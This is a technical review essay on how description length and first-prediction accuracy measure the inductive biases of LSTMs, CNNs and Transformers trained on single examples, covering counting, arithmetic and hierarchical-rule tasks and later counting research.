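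At each step, the network trains from its original initial weights on everything sent so far. Alice and Bob could instead continue training the network they already have, as long as they both did so. Restarting means that every prediction comes from the same training procedure applied to a larger data set, unaffected by any rule the network had learned at an earlier step. It also means that the measure takes a lot of computation. For one learner in the counting task, at one training length, twenty held-out answers for each of two rules and 100 seeds require about 4,000 training runs.

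If Alice instead sent all of a rule's answers in a single block after the training data, the network would never train on them, and L would be the sum of the log losses, −log p, of the network that FPA evaluates. L would then be a graded version of FPA. Sending the answers one by one makes L also depend on how quickly the learner picks up the rule once examples of it arrive. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which uses the same code to study what trained language models represent internally, relates the code's length to the area under a learning curve. L is the area under a graph of the loss on the next example against the number of examples seen.

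Very different curves can have the same area under them. Probabilities of 0.05, 1 and 1 give a total of 3.0 nats, as do three probabilities of 0.37. In the first case, the learner starts out almost certain of something else and switches after one example. In the second, it leans moderately toward the rule and never improves.

The rule with the shorter description can differ from the rule the trained network follows. Suppose the network gives rule A's answer to the first held-out input a probability of 0.6 and rule B's answer 0.3, so greedy decoding returns A's. After the network trains on one more example, the probability of the next correct answer is 0.2 under A and 0.95 under B. The description lengths are then 2.12 nats for A and 1.26 for B. Kharitonov and Chaabouni report that the two measures agreed wherever FPA gave a clear answer, but the definitions do not guarantee this agreement.

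Longer answers also tend to need more nats, because every token adds to the total, including the end-of-sequence token. In the composition task, a network that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 40 output symbols and the end token would need 4 × ln 41 = 14.9 nats for the composed answer, which has three symbols and the end token. It would need only 7.4 nats for the memorised answer, which has one symbol and the end token. A network with no preference for either rule would therefore appear to prefer memorisation. The effect is small compared with differences of hundreds of nats, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

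### Where the measure comes from

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces the principle behind description length to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen and summarises it as the view that the shortest description of some data is their best explanation. In 1984, Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid both arrived at the method of encoding each item with a model fitted to the earlier ones. Dawid proposed it as a way of making forecasts and called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Peter Grünwald's 2004 *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni cite, explains that forecasting and coding are the same problem here because the length of the code equals the total log loss from predicting each item given the ones before it.

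Blier and Ollivier brought the method to deep networks, along with the Alice and Bob story and the practice of retraining only between blocks. In the prequential code, Alice never sends the network's weights, because Bob can reproduce them. This code reduced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, from 166,000 bits to 45,300, and those of the MNIST digits from 199,000 to 4,100. Blier and Ollivier found the alternative, sending the weights first and then the outputs, hopeless for image classifiers. At 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels take with no model.

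The same problem would arise in the 2020 experiments. The LSTM encoder alone has over a million weights, and sending them would take so many bits that it would hide any difference between two rules that apply to a handful of short strings.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni list accounting for a model's complexity as an advantage of description length, although the message contains no weights. Blier and Ollivier had argued that L still includes the bits needed to describe the model, as the difference between L and the number of bits needed to send the same outputs with the final trained network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, object that this is only an intuition, since every bit of the message encodes an output, but they then prove a version of it. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average of that difference is an upper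 bound on a suitably defined description length of the trained weights. The theorem concerns averages over data drawn from a probability distribution, so it only indirectly supports a measurement on a few hand-made strings.

### What the result depends on

A description length depends on the whole training recipe, so the same architecture can have several. Blier and Ollivier trained one image network with and without data augmentation and batch normalisation, and got different code lengths. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) builds this dependence into the definition, treating the code length as the information in a data set relative to a learning algorithm. In the 2020 experiments, a shorter description therefore shows that a rule is easier to learn for a particular setup, such as an LSTM trained for 3,000 updates with dropout of 0.5, but not necessarily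 for LSTMs in general.

*Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021), which uses description length to study data sets, describes a way to reduce this dependence. Alice trains several kinds of model and sends each block with whichever gives the shortest code, plus a few bits telling Bob which one she used. This suits a researcher studying the data, but it would defeat the purpose of the 2020 experiments, which study the peculiarities of one learner.

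The order of the examples also affects the result, because a network may learn more from some examples than from others. In *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, Grünwald and Steven de Rooij report Rissanen's proposal to use whichever order gives the shortest code. Kharitonov and Chaabouni instead average over random orders, one for each seed. They compare the two rules with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference could be due to chance.

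Larger blocks require fewer training runs but usually lengthen the code, because Alice sends the last output in a block without having trained on the others. Description lengths from tasks with different block sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Published figures also differ within the hierarchical task. The Transformer's description length for the hierarchical rule is 4.84 nats in one table and 1.21, exactly a quarter, in another, and the LSTM and CNN figures differ by the same factor. Since this task used blocks of four, one table probably counts per block and the other per example. The ranking of the rules is the same in both.

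Prequential codes are known to work poorly with little data. A large network trained on a few examples can be confidently wrong about the next one, and these early losses stay in the total. In one of Blier and Ollivier's runs on CIFAR-10, the network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but the total code length took 5,000 images to fall below the length without a model. They recommend switching between models to avoid this. Early losses are a nuisance in data compression, but the 2020 experiments set out to measure what a learner expects after one example, so their totals consist entirely of such losses. The losing rule's description length therefore has no upper limit. An answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ adds 230 nats. If one architecture needs 600 nats for a rule and another needs 100, the first may just be more confident in its own answer and no further from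 learning the rule.

A more technical criticism concerns the use of these codes to choose between models. Grünwald and de Rooij studied simple statistical models with one adjustable parameter. For such a model, the prequential code needs about ½ ln n nats more than the best fixed setting of the parameter on n data points, as long as the data really come from the model. When they do not, the excess becomes

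½ · (variance of the data / variance under the best-fitting model) · ln n.

Other standard codes keep the usual rate. The prequential code therefore treats correct and incorrect models differently when a researcher compares them, and in experiments it picked the wrong model more often than the alternatives did. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) presented codes of the same general type that reach the usual rate even when the model is wrong.

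The criticism applies to comparing two models on the same data, whereas Kharitonov and Chaabouni's main comparison keeps the same network and changes the data, to test which of two sets of answers the network learns more easily. The formula also describes one-parameter models and long runs of data, while their networks have a million weights and learn from twenty strings. The criticism is more relevant to their further claim that description length permits fair comparisons between architectures. That claim is already in doubt because the penalty for confident errors has no upper limit.

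## Counting, adding, multiplying or repeating the stored answer

After training on a single arithmetic example, the CNN and the Transformer in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments gave the stored output for nearly every input. The LSTMs did this only when the example was short. After longer examples, their output length changed with the input length, and many runs followed an arithmetic rule without a mistake.

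### Counting or memorising

In the counting task, the networks were trained on a single example, a string of l a's paired with a string of l b's. The table gives the LSTMs' results on the held-out lengths.

| LSTM | l | FPA, count | FPA, memorise | Nats, count | Nats, memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 88.27 | 48.67 |
| No attention | 20 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 2.49 | 55.67 |
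| No attention | 30 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 72.67 |
| No attention | 40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 97.51 |
| Attention | 10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 98.12 | 8.46 |
| Attention | 20 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 5.73 | 49.33 |
| Attention | 30 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 83.48 |
| Attention | 40 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 7.84 | 121.48 |

The CNN memorised in more than 90% of runs at each of the four lengths, and the Transformer in at least 97%. Neither network learned the counting rule in any run. For the CNN, the counting rule took more than 592 nats and memorisation took at most about 1. For the Transformer, the counting rule took more than 113 nats and memorisation at most about 11.

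At length 20, only 7% of the runs of the LSTM without attention counted perfectly, but the counting rule took 2.49 nats, compared with 55.67 for memorisation. Most runs probably came close to counting but missed one or more of the twenty held-out lengths.

The results at length 10 are harder to interpret because the test range is widest there relative to the training length. Description length does not remove this difficulty, since it uses the same test strings as FPA.

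Kharitonov and Chaabouni also compare the LSTMs with and without attention at length 40, where both count almost perfectly. The LSTM without attention has the shorter description length, 0.01 nats against 7.84, which they take as evidence that it has the stronger bias toward counting. Their own check on network size undermines this, because the order reverses with 128 hidden units instead of 512 (8.25 nats without attention and 0.01 with it), and both description lengths are 0.00 nats with 1,024 units.

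### Adding or multiplying

The second task pairs l a's with 2l b's, which fits memorising, adding l and multiplying by two.

| LSTM | l | FPA, add | FPA, multiply | FPA, memorise | Nats, add | Nats, multiply | Nats, memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 5 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.12 | 50.83 | 18.60 |
| No attention | 10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 26.58 | 25.15 |
| No attention | 15 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 19.24 | 4.67 | 43.65 |
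| No attention | 20 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 25.42 | 0.31 | 57.32 |
| Attention | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 45.88 | 77.86 | 0.01 |
| Attention | 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 13.69 | 18.16 | 26.44 |
| Attention | 15 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 20.18 | 4.07 | 46.36 |
| Attention | 20 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 30.26 | 1.40 | 58.84 |

Doubling the training example's length from ten to twenty moved the LSTM without attention from adding in 95% of runs to multiplying in 94%. With attention, the network memorised at length 5, split between all three rules at length 10, and multiplied at 15 and 20. (The paper's text has the description of the memorisation rule getting shorter as l grows, but its table has it getting longer, in line with the FPA.)

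The CNN and the Transformer memorised in every run at every length. The two rules they did not follow can still be ranked by description length, which for the Transformer was at least 38.77 nats for adding and 50.64 nats for multiplying. This is weak evidence of a leaning toward addition, because the adding rule's answers are closer in length to the stored output, and a memorising network is likely to assign them higher probability for that reason alone.

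The next table gives the LSTMs' FPA for the four candidate rules when the training example tripled the length.

| LSTM | l | 3l (memorise) | 2l + m | l + 2m | 3m (multiply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 5 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No attention | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| No attention | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| No attention | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
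| Attention | 5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Attention | 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Attention | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Attention | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The last two rows are based on fewer runs than the others. Only 51% of the LSTMs with attention learned the training example at length 15, and only 21% at length 20. The FPA values at length 20 add up to 0.81, so they must be shares of the successful runs, and 0.62 means 13 runs out of 21. The successful runs may be unrepresentative, since whatever helped them fit sixty b's might also have affected which rule they learned. The CNN and the Transformer learned the training example in at least 97% of runs.

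### The slope of the rule

Every candidate rule in the three tasks is a straight line. If the training example pairs l a's with k·l b's, then for an input of m a's each rule writes

n = s·m + (k − s)·l

b's. The slope s is the number of b's added for each extra a, and (k − s)·l is a fixed part that stays the same whatever the input. Memorisation has slope 0 and multiplication has slope k. Adding l in the doubling task has slope 1, and so does counting, which is multiplication by one.

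With longer training examples, the LSTMs tended toward steeper slopes in all three tasks. In the tripling task, the LSTM without attention had slope 1 in about half its runs at length 5, slope 2 in 92% at length 10, and slope 3 in 78% at length 20. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that the networks "avoid adding very large integers" and switch to multiplication.

The results for the LSTM without attention support this more precisely than the remark does. The networks frequently combined a fixed part with a positive slope only when the fixed part was ten, where the FPA values were 0.95 (adding at length 10), 0.92 (l + 2m at length 10) and 0.49 (2l + m at length 5). When the fixed part was fifteen, the values were 0.07 and 0.13, and when it was twenty, they were at most 0.01. A fixed part of five was also rare, so a smaller fixed part is not simply easier. The pattern is weaker with attention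 and rests on about a dozen figures.

The size of the integer cannot fully explain this, however, because other settings also made LSTMs add twenty. The table covers the counting task at length 40 and the doubling task at length 20. The standard network has one layer, 512 hidden units and a dropout probability of 0.5, and each of the other rows changes one of these settings.

| LSTM | Setting | Count | Memorise (counting task) | Add | Multiply | Memorise (doubling task) |
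|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | Standard | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| No attention | 3 layers | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| No attention | 10 layers | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| No attention | 128 units | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No attention | No dropout | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention | Standard | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
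| Attention | 3 layers | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Attention | 10 layers | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Attention | 128 units | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention | No dropout | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

More layers, fewer units and no dropout all lowered the slope, as a shorter training example does. With three layers, the LSTM with attention added twenty in 65% of its runs. The LSTM without attention had a shorter description length for adding than for multiplying, both with no dropout (5.00 nats against 35.55) and with 128 units (7.56 against 19.66), though no run with 128 units was perfect. Larger networks changed the results less. With 1,024 units, both LSTMs always counted, and they multiplied in 75% of runs without attention and in all runs with it. The embedding size also made little difference.

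Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that the number of layers has little impact, because varying it changed which rule had the significantly shorter description in three of the 136 settings they tested across all four tasks. But depth has a large effect on the LSTMs' FPA. For LSTMs without attention, the FPA for counting falls from 1.00 to 0.06 as layers are added. Slower learning in deep LSTMs could account for some of the fall, since networks of every depth were trained for the same 3,000 updates.

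Dropout made memorisation less common in the LSTMs but more common in the CNN and the Transformer. On the counting task, the CNN memorised in 55% of runs without dropout and in 98% at a dropout probability of 0.2. The Transformer's share rose from 65% to 100%.

Otherwise, the CNN and the Transformer hardly changed. At every depth, hidden size and embedding size where enough runs learned the training example, at least 91% of them memorised. Both models also memorised when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, in the few cases where it fitted the example reliably. The variant closest to a decoder-only language model memorised in all 20 runs on each task. Its description lengths were 160 nats for counting, 72 for adding, 121 for multiplying and 0.00 for memorisation.

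### Why an LSTM might count

An LSTM's cell state can grow by about one with each symbol, so it can act as a counter. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) also gives the settings for counting down and for pausing. When the gates iₜ and fₜ are both 1, setting the new content gₜ to −1 lowers the count. Setting iₜ to 0 while fₜ stays at 1 leaves the count unchanged. All these values are at the limits of their ranges or at zero, so they are relatively easy to reach and maintain during training.

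Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit networks to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was accurate up to n = 256, but beyond that it began to accept strings with one b too many. The GRU, whose state is bounded, made the same mistake from n = 39, well within its training range. The LSTM's counter was slightly inexact because its gates did not quite reach their limits. It might go up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b, and these errors accumulate. Such drift could explain why Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTM without attention often came close to a perfect counting score at length 20 without reaching it.

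Weiss and colleagues trained on many correct and incorrect strings, so their result does not explain why an LSTM would count after one example. The way the decoders work may explain this behavior, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni did not test that explanation.

To reproduce the training example, a decoder has to write a b at some steps and the end-of-sequence token at a later one. It can learn when to stop only from something that differs between those steps. In an LSTM without attention, this is the decoder's running state, which starts from the encoder's last state. Suppose that the encoder raises a number in this state by α for each a, training adds a constant θ, and the decoder lowers the number by β for each b and stops at zero. The output then has

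n = (α·m + θ) / β

symbols, with slope α/β and fixed part θ/β. An extra a delays the stop, although training never included a second length. Memorising requires α = 0, so the network would have to prevent the input's length from affecting the decoder.

The Transformer and CNN decoders receive a position vector at every output step, so they can learn to stop at step l + 1 from that step's vector alone, without using the input. Because the input had the same length at every training update, the training data could not show whether the stopping point depended on that length.

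The Transformer's encoder also has weaker information about length than an LSTM's. In a string of identical a's with no other signal, every position has the same value vector v. Attention weights sum to one, so the output is Σⱼ αⱼv = v for ten a's or forty, and additional layers cannot recover the difference. The decoder can receive information about length only if something makes the positions differ, such as position vectors or the end-of-sequence token that Kharitonov and Chaabouni append to each string. If every position gets equal weight, this token makes up 1/(m + 1) of the average. Its share falls from 9.1% to 8.3% between ten and eleven a's, but only from 2.44% to 2.38% between forty and forty-one. A counting LSTM changes its state by the same amount at the forty-first symbol as at the eleventh.

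This explanation accounts for the difference between architectures better than for the differences among LSTMs. An LSTM with attention memorised in 97% of runs when trained to double five a's, and in 68% of runs on the counting task without dropout, so a network that can count does not necessarily do so. Kharitonov and Chaabouni did not include a GRU trained on the same single example, which would be a more direct test because a GRU reads the string in the same way as an LSTM but cannot count without limit.

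The shift from adding to multiplying may not require any difficulty with large integers. Take a learner that predicts the output length as s·m + b, starts with both numbers at zero, and uses gradient descent on the squared error for one example. Each update moves s by l times as much as b, because s is multiplied by the input's length. Training ends with

s = k·l² / (l² + 1) and b = k·l / (l² + 1),

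so a longer example gives a steeper slope and a smaller fixed part. But for doubling at length 5, the slope is already 1.92, when the real LSTMs either memorised or followed no clear rule. The calculation gets the direction of the shift right and its location wrong. It also leaves out dropout, depth and the Adam optimiser.

### Learning to count from many examples

A single example cannot show whether a Transformer would count if the data ruled out memorisation. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained networks to write how many a's they had read so far at each position in a string. They trained the networks on counts up to 50 and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. Their Transformers followed GPT-2's design, had one, two or four layers, and trained for at least 312,500 steps on batches of 32 strings.

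The test would have been unfair if the network had never trained on the position vectors and number tokens it needed for longer counts. Chang and Bisk therefore numbered the positions from a random starting point, so that training covered all of them. They also added the list of numbers to the training data, so that the network saw the tokens for 51 to 100. The Transformers learned to recite the list but got 0% of the counts above 50 right.

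The network learned the larger numbers better with two other formats. In one, it counted a helper symbol, b, up to 100 but counted a's only up to 50. In the other, each string began with a number k and the count continued from there, so the count at the first a was k + 1. This let every number up to 100 appear in training without any string having more than 50 a's.

Further tasks keep the answers within a small range. In modular counting, the count restarts after every ten symbols. In selective counting, the sequence mixes ten kinds of symbol, and the answer at each position is how often that position's symbol has occurred so far. A final task combines the two by counting each kind of symbol modulo four.

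Chang and Bisk compared five ways of giving a Transformer positions. The first two, sine waves and learned vectors, are the methods used in the 2020 Transformer and CNN. Rotary codes rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the comparison between them depends on their distance. Scalar codes store the position as a single number in one dimension of the vector. The fifth option has no position code, but each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. They also tested five recurrent networks, including three newer designs (S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6) that can process a whole string in parallel during training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on inputs longer than those in training, for four-layer networks and the best of five seeds.

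| Network | Helper symbol | Helper and shifted start | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Selective | Selective, modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position code | 100 | 100 | 46.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 91.8 |
| Transformer, sine waves | 71.7 | 95.6 | 48.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Transformer, learned vectors | 69.3 | 100 | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Transformer, rotary | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 11.8 | 52.5 | 39.8 |
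| Transformer, scalar | 99.8 | 99.8 | 83.8 | 12.1 | 98.2 | 54.6 |
| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85.3 | 100 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72.9 | 37.8 |
| Mamba | 76.5 | 100 | 97.5 | 16.6 | 97.0 | 59.7 |
| RWKV-v6 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 12.8 | 100 | 56.8 |

The LSTM was the only network to score 100% on every task, and it did so with either one layer or four. No Transformer did well on all six tasks. But four-layer Transformers with sine waves or learned vectors counted perfectly within the training range on nearly every task, so the memorisation in the 2020 experiments does not mean that Transformers cannot count.

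These scores measure something different from FPA. Chang and Bisk report the best checkpoint from the best seed, so the table shows what training can reach but gives little indication of the usual result. On the shifted-start task, a two-layer Transformer with sine waves had a best score of 78.7% and a median of 2.0%, while the four-layer Mamba had a best score of 97.5% and a median of 51.7%. The LSTM's median was 100% on every task.

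The modular results support the argument about identical vectors. Rotary codes change the queries and keys but not the values, so attention gives the same output at every position in a string of a's, as it does with no position code. Transformers with rotary codes and with no code both scored only about 12%, even within the training range. Chang and Bisk isolated the cause by training one-layer Transformers to mark the first symbol in a string of identical symbols. The networks marked it every time with sine waves, learned vectors or scalar codes, and never with rotary codes or no code. Adding a distinct token at the start raised both failing kinds to 100% on modular counting within the training range. Beyond that range, the four-layer networks reached only 41.6% with rotary codes and 8.6% with no code. A distinct token therefore makes length available to the network but does not ensure that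 the network uses it correctly at new lengths.

Position codes can also interfere with counting. Selective counting requires attention to depend on which symbol appears, not where it appears. A two-layer Transformer without position codes scored 94.1% on this task, while one with learned position vectors scored 13.9%. Rotary codes favour nearby symbols, and Chang and Bisk think this bias is hard to undo through training.

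Rotary codes had the best result on the shifted-start task, where the opening number differs from the a's. A four-layer network trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols scored 98.9% when tested on up to 100 symbols, but only 22.1% on up to 200.

The shifted start probably reconciles the simple recurrent network's results with Weiss and colleagues' argument that a network with a bounded state cannot count without limit. Training covered every step from one number to the next up to 100, such as 72 to 73 in a string that began at 50. If the network's state represents the current number, it only has to repeat learned steps to count to the seventy-third a. Counting to 100 this way requires a hundred distinguishable states, not an unlimited counter. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs had no comparable help, because they had to produce outputs of lengths that never occurred in training.

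Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer recurrent networks fell behind because their designers removed the nonlinear function from the state update to allow parallel training. That change probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since the linear update hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + 1 can count. S4 also has linear updates, and it scored 100% on modular counting, while Mamba and RWKV-v6 scored below 17%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, tested transformers on sequences made by adding two repeating sequences modulo a fixed number. With modulo 10, repeating 1, 2, 3 and repeating 1, 2 combine into 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. Transformers learned the combinations in the training data but failed on new ones, including combinations of periods that had appeared separately in training. Liu and colleagues report similar failures for Mamba and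 RWKV. Denser data and larger models helped with new combinations of familiar periods, but only slightly with periods outside the training range.

### Counts that a model represents but does not report

A network may fail to count because its internal vectors lack the number or because its output does not follow the number they contain. The one-example experiments could not distinguish these two failures, but work on large language models in 2026 does. Bai and Mehrotra's *Count Me If You Can* studied two models of about 30 billion parameters that counted well for small numbers and poorly for large ones. A linear function of the models' internal activations still recovered the correct count when the answer was wrong. The typical activations for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for small counts, so they were harder to tell apart when the model produced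 its answer.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen 2.5-32B, an open model asked to count the words in short lists. A linear probe, fitted to activations in a late layer, gave the right count for at least 85% of lists at every length except twelve, where it was right for 75%. The model's own accuracy was 25% or lower at some odd lengths. It tended to answer 12 for eleven words and 14 for fifteen, which a gradually drifting counter would not explain. In other tests of exact counting, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) finds that accuracy falls from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 lengths, a fairly narrow boundary.

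These models learned from vast amounts of text, so we can infer little from their errors about the bias of a small network trained on one example. But the errors do show that a wrong output length is weak evidence that a model lacks information. Kharitonov and Chaabouni examined only outputs and their probabilities, so their results don't show whether their memorising Transformers represented the length of the new input but did not use it.

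## Middle symbol, fifth symbol or rarest symbol

The CNN and the Transformer both repeated the stored answer on the arithmetic tasks, but they learned different rules on the hierarchical task, where the answer to all four training strings is both the middle symbol and the fifth. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested strings of other lengths, every CNN run always returned the fifth symbol, while 69% of Transformer runs always returned the middle one.

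| Network | FPA, hierarchical | FPA, linear | Nats, hierarchical | Nats, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.69 | 0.00 | 4.84 | 35.04 |
| Decoder-only variant | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 74.90 |
| CNN | 0.00 | 1.00 | 202.64 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, attention | 0.30 | 0.00 | 26.32 | 57.20 |
| LSTM, no attention | 0.05 | 0.00 | 31.04 | 61.84 |

The decoder-only variant used embeddings of size 64 instead of 16. The standard Transformer also followed the hierarchical rule in every run when its embeddings were of size 64 or 256.

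The CNN's choice fits its design, since its learned position vectors let the decoder attend directly to the fifth place.

The Transformer's result was more surprising, because nothing in its design refers to nested structure. Kharitonov and Chaabouni took it as support for a theory from *Rethinking Innateness* (Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, 1998) that human biases can arise from low-level constraints on the brain's wiring, without any explicit encoding of linguistic structure. An earlier finding by McCoy and colleagues is evidence against this theory, because they saw a consistent hierarchical preference only in a network that received the correct parse of each sentence.

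### How firm the LSTMs' preference is

Few LSTM runs followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, so the main evidence that LSTMs prefer it is description length. Both LSTMs needed about half as many nats for the hierarchical rule as for the linear one, a statistically significant difference.

On average, however, the LSTMs predicted the hierarchical rule's answers worse than a learner that gave a and b equal probability would. Such a learner would need 16 × ln 2 = 11.1 nats for either rule on the test's sixteen new strings, while the LSTMs needed 26 and 31 nats for the hierarchical rule.

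A network can do badly under both rules if it is confident but inconsistent. Suppose it gives the middle symbol a probability of 99% at one length and 1% at another. The second answer adds 4.6 nats to its description length under the hierarchical rule, and the first adds 4.6 nats under the linear rule. The LSTMs' description lengths therefore show that the hierarchical rule was easier for them to learn than the linear one, but not that they had learned it.

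The preference also weakened in larger LSTMs. With three layers, no LSTM run was perfect, though the hierarchical rule still had the shorter description. With 1,024 hidden units and no attention, the linear rule had the shorter description (47.24 nats against 60.24), but the difference was not significant. The CNN and the Transformer kept their preferences in every setting where enough runs learned the four training strings. With three layers, the CNN's FPA for the linear rule fell to 0.70 and the Transformer's for the hierarchical rule fell to 0.56. With ten layers, none of the networks learned the training strings reliably.

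### Whether dropout explains the disagreement over LSTMs

McCoy and colleagues had found that LSTMs strongly prefer a linear rule when turning statements into questions. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the disagreement to dropout. They used a dropout probability of 0.5 and say the earlier study used 0.1. McCoy and colleagues do not include a dropout rate in their list of training settings.

The next table shows Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results from varying dropout on their own task. Its description lengths are a quarter of those above for the same runs, because the published version of the paper still divides the totals by four in the dropout table but no longer does so in the main table.

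| Network | Dropout | FPA, hierarchical | FPA, linear | Nats ÷ 4, hierarchical | Nats ÷ 4, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.38 | 17.72 |
| LSTM, no attention | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.09 | 19.87 |
| LSTM, no attention | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7.76 | 15.46 |
| LSTM, attention | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.12 | 28.61 |
| LSTM, attention | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.63 | 17.55 |
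| LSTM, attention | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 6.58 | 14.30 |
| CNN | 0 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 68.48 | 0.44 |
| CNN | 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 99.42 | 1.16 |
| CNN | 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 50.66 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.99 | 8.56 |
| Transformer | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 13.09 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.21 | 8.76 |

Without dropout, the LSTMs no longer preferred the hierarchical rule, but they did not come to prefer the linear rule either. Neither difference in description length was significant, and no run followed either rule perfectly. McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs fronted the first auxiliary in about 95% of cases or more. Dropout could explain why those networks lacked a hierarchical preference, but on this evidence it does not explain their strong linear preference.

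The two studies differ in many other ways. McCoy and colleagues trained on 100,000 sentences in batches of five, for at least 30,000 batches, whereas the 2020 networks made 3,000 updates on four strings. McCoy and colleagues also report that the learning rate and hidden size can change which rule a network follows. The linear rules differ too. Moving the first auxiliary requires finding the first word of a certain kind, wherever it stands, while the linear rule for strings always picks the same position, so a network could favour one and not the other. Varying dropout on the English sentences would test the explanation directly, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

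The table also shows that the Transformer's result depended on dropout. Without dropout, only 5% of its runs followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, compared with all of them with a dropout rate of 0.2.

### A rule the first test could not detect

Wilson and Frank pointed out that a least-frequent-symbol rule also fits the four training strings and gives the hierarchical answer on every string in the 2020 test. This rule returns whichever symbol in the input occurs least often. They call it counting, but it has nothing to do with the length of the output. In aaaabaaaa, the b is both the middle symbol and the rarest. In a string of nine a's, a is the only symbol and so the rarest by default.

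In every mixed string in the 2020 test, only the middle symbol differs from the rest. An experimenter has to move the differing symbol to tell the two rules apart.

| Input | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol | Rarest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaab | a | b | b |

The 2020 test contained strings like aabaa, which separate the linear rule from the other two but not those two from each other. The string abaaa separates those two, because only a network that follows the least-frequent-symbol rule should answer b. The string aaaab singles out the hierarchical rule. With only two possible answers, no string can give the three rules three different outputs, so the test needs several kinds of string.

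Wilson and Frank therefore tested strings with the odd symbol in every position. They describe each string as m copies of one symbol, then the odd one, then n more copies, with m + n = d and d from 2 to 6. As written, this gives strings of three to seven symbols, some with no middle symbol and some with no fifth. They probably meant m + n = 2d, which gives the same lengths as the 2020 test. In that case there are 90 mixed strings, and only ten have the odd symbol in the middle.

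Each architecture was trained 100 times on the original four examples, with the same settings as in 2020. The Transformer followed the least-frequent-symbol rule perfectly in 79% of runs and the hierarchical rule in none. The CNN followed the linear rule in 84%. No LSTM run, with or without attention, followed any of the three rules perfectly.

If the new test covers the old lengths, the 79% of Transformer runs that always returned the rarest symbol would all have counted as perfectly hierarchical in 2020. Kharitonov and Chaabouni observed 69%, but chance could produce a ten-point difference between two samples of 100 seeds. The rarest-symbol rule can therefore account for the whole original result.

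A Transformer can follow this rule without using position, because attention with equal weights preserves the proportion of a's to b's. The feed-forward part then has to turn that proportion into an answer. This mapping is not simple, because as the share of b's goes from 0 to 1/9, then 8/9, then 1, the correct answer goes from a to b, back to a, and to b again. Returning the middle symbol at a new length seems harder still, because the network would have to relate each position to the length of the string. Neither study looked inside the networks, so this account remains untested.

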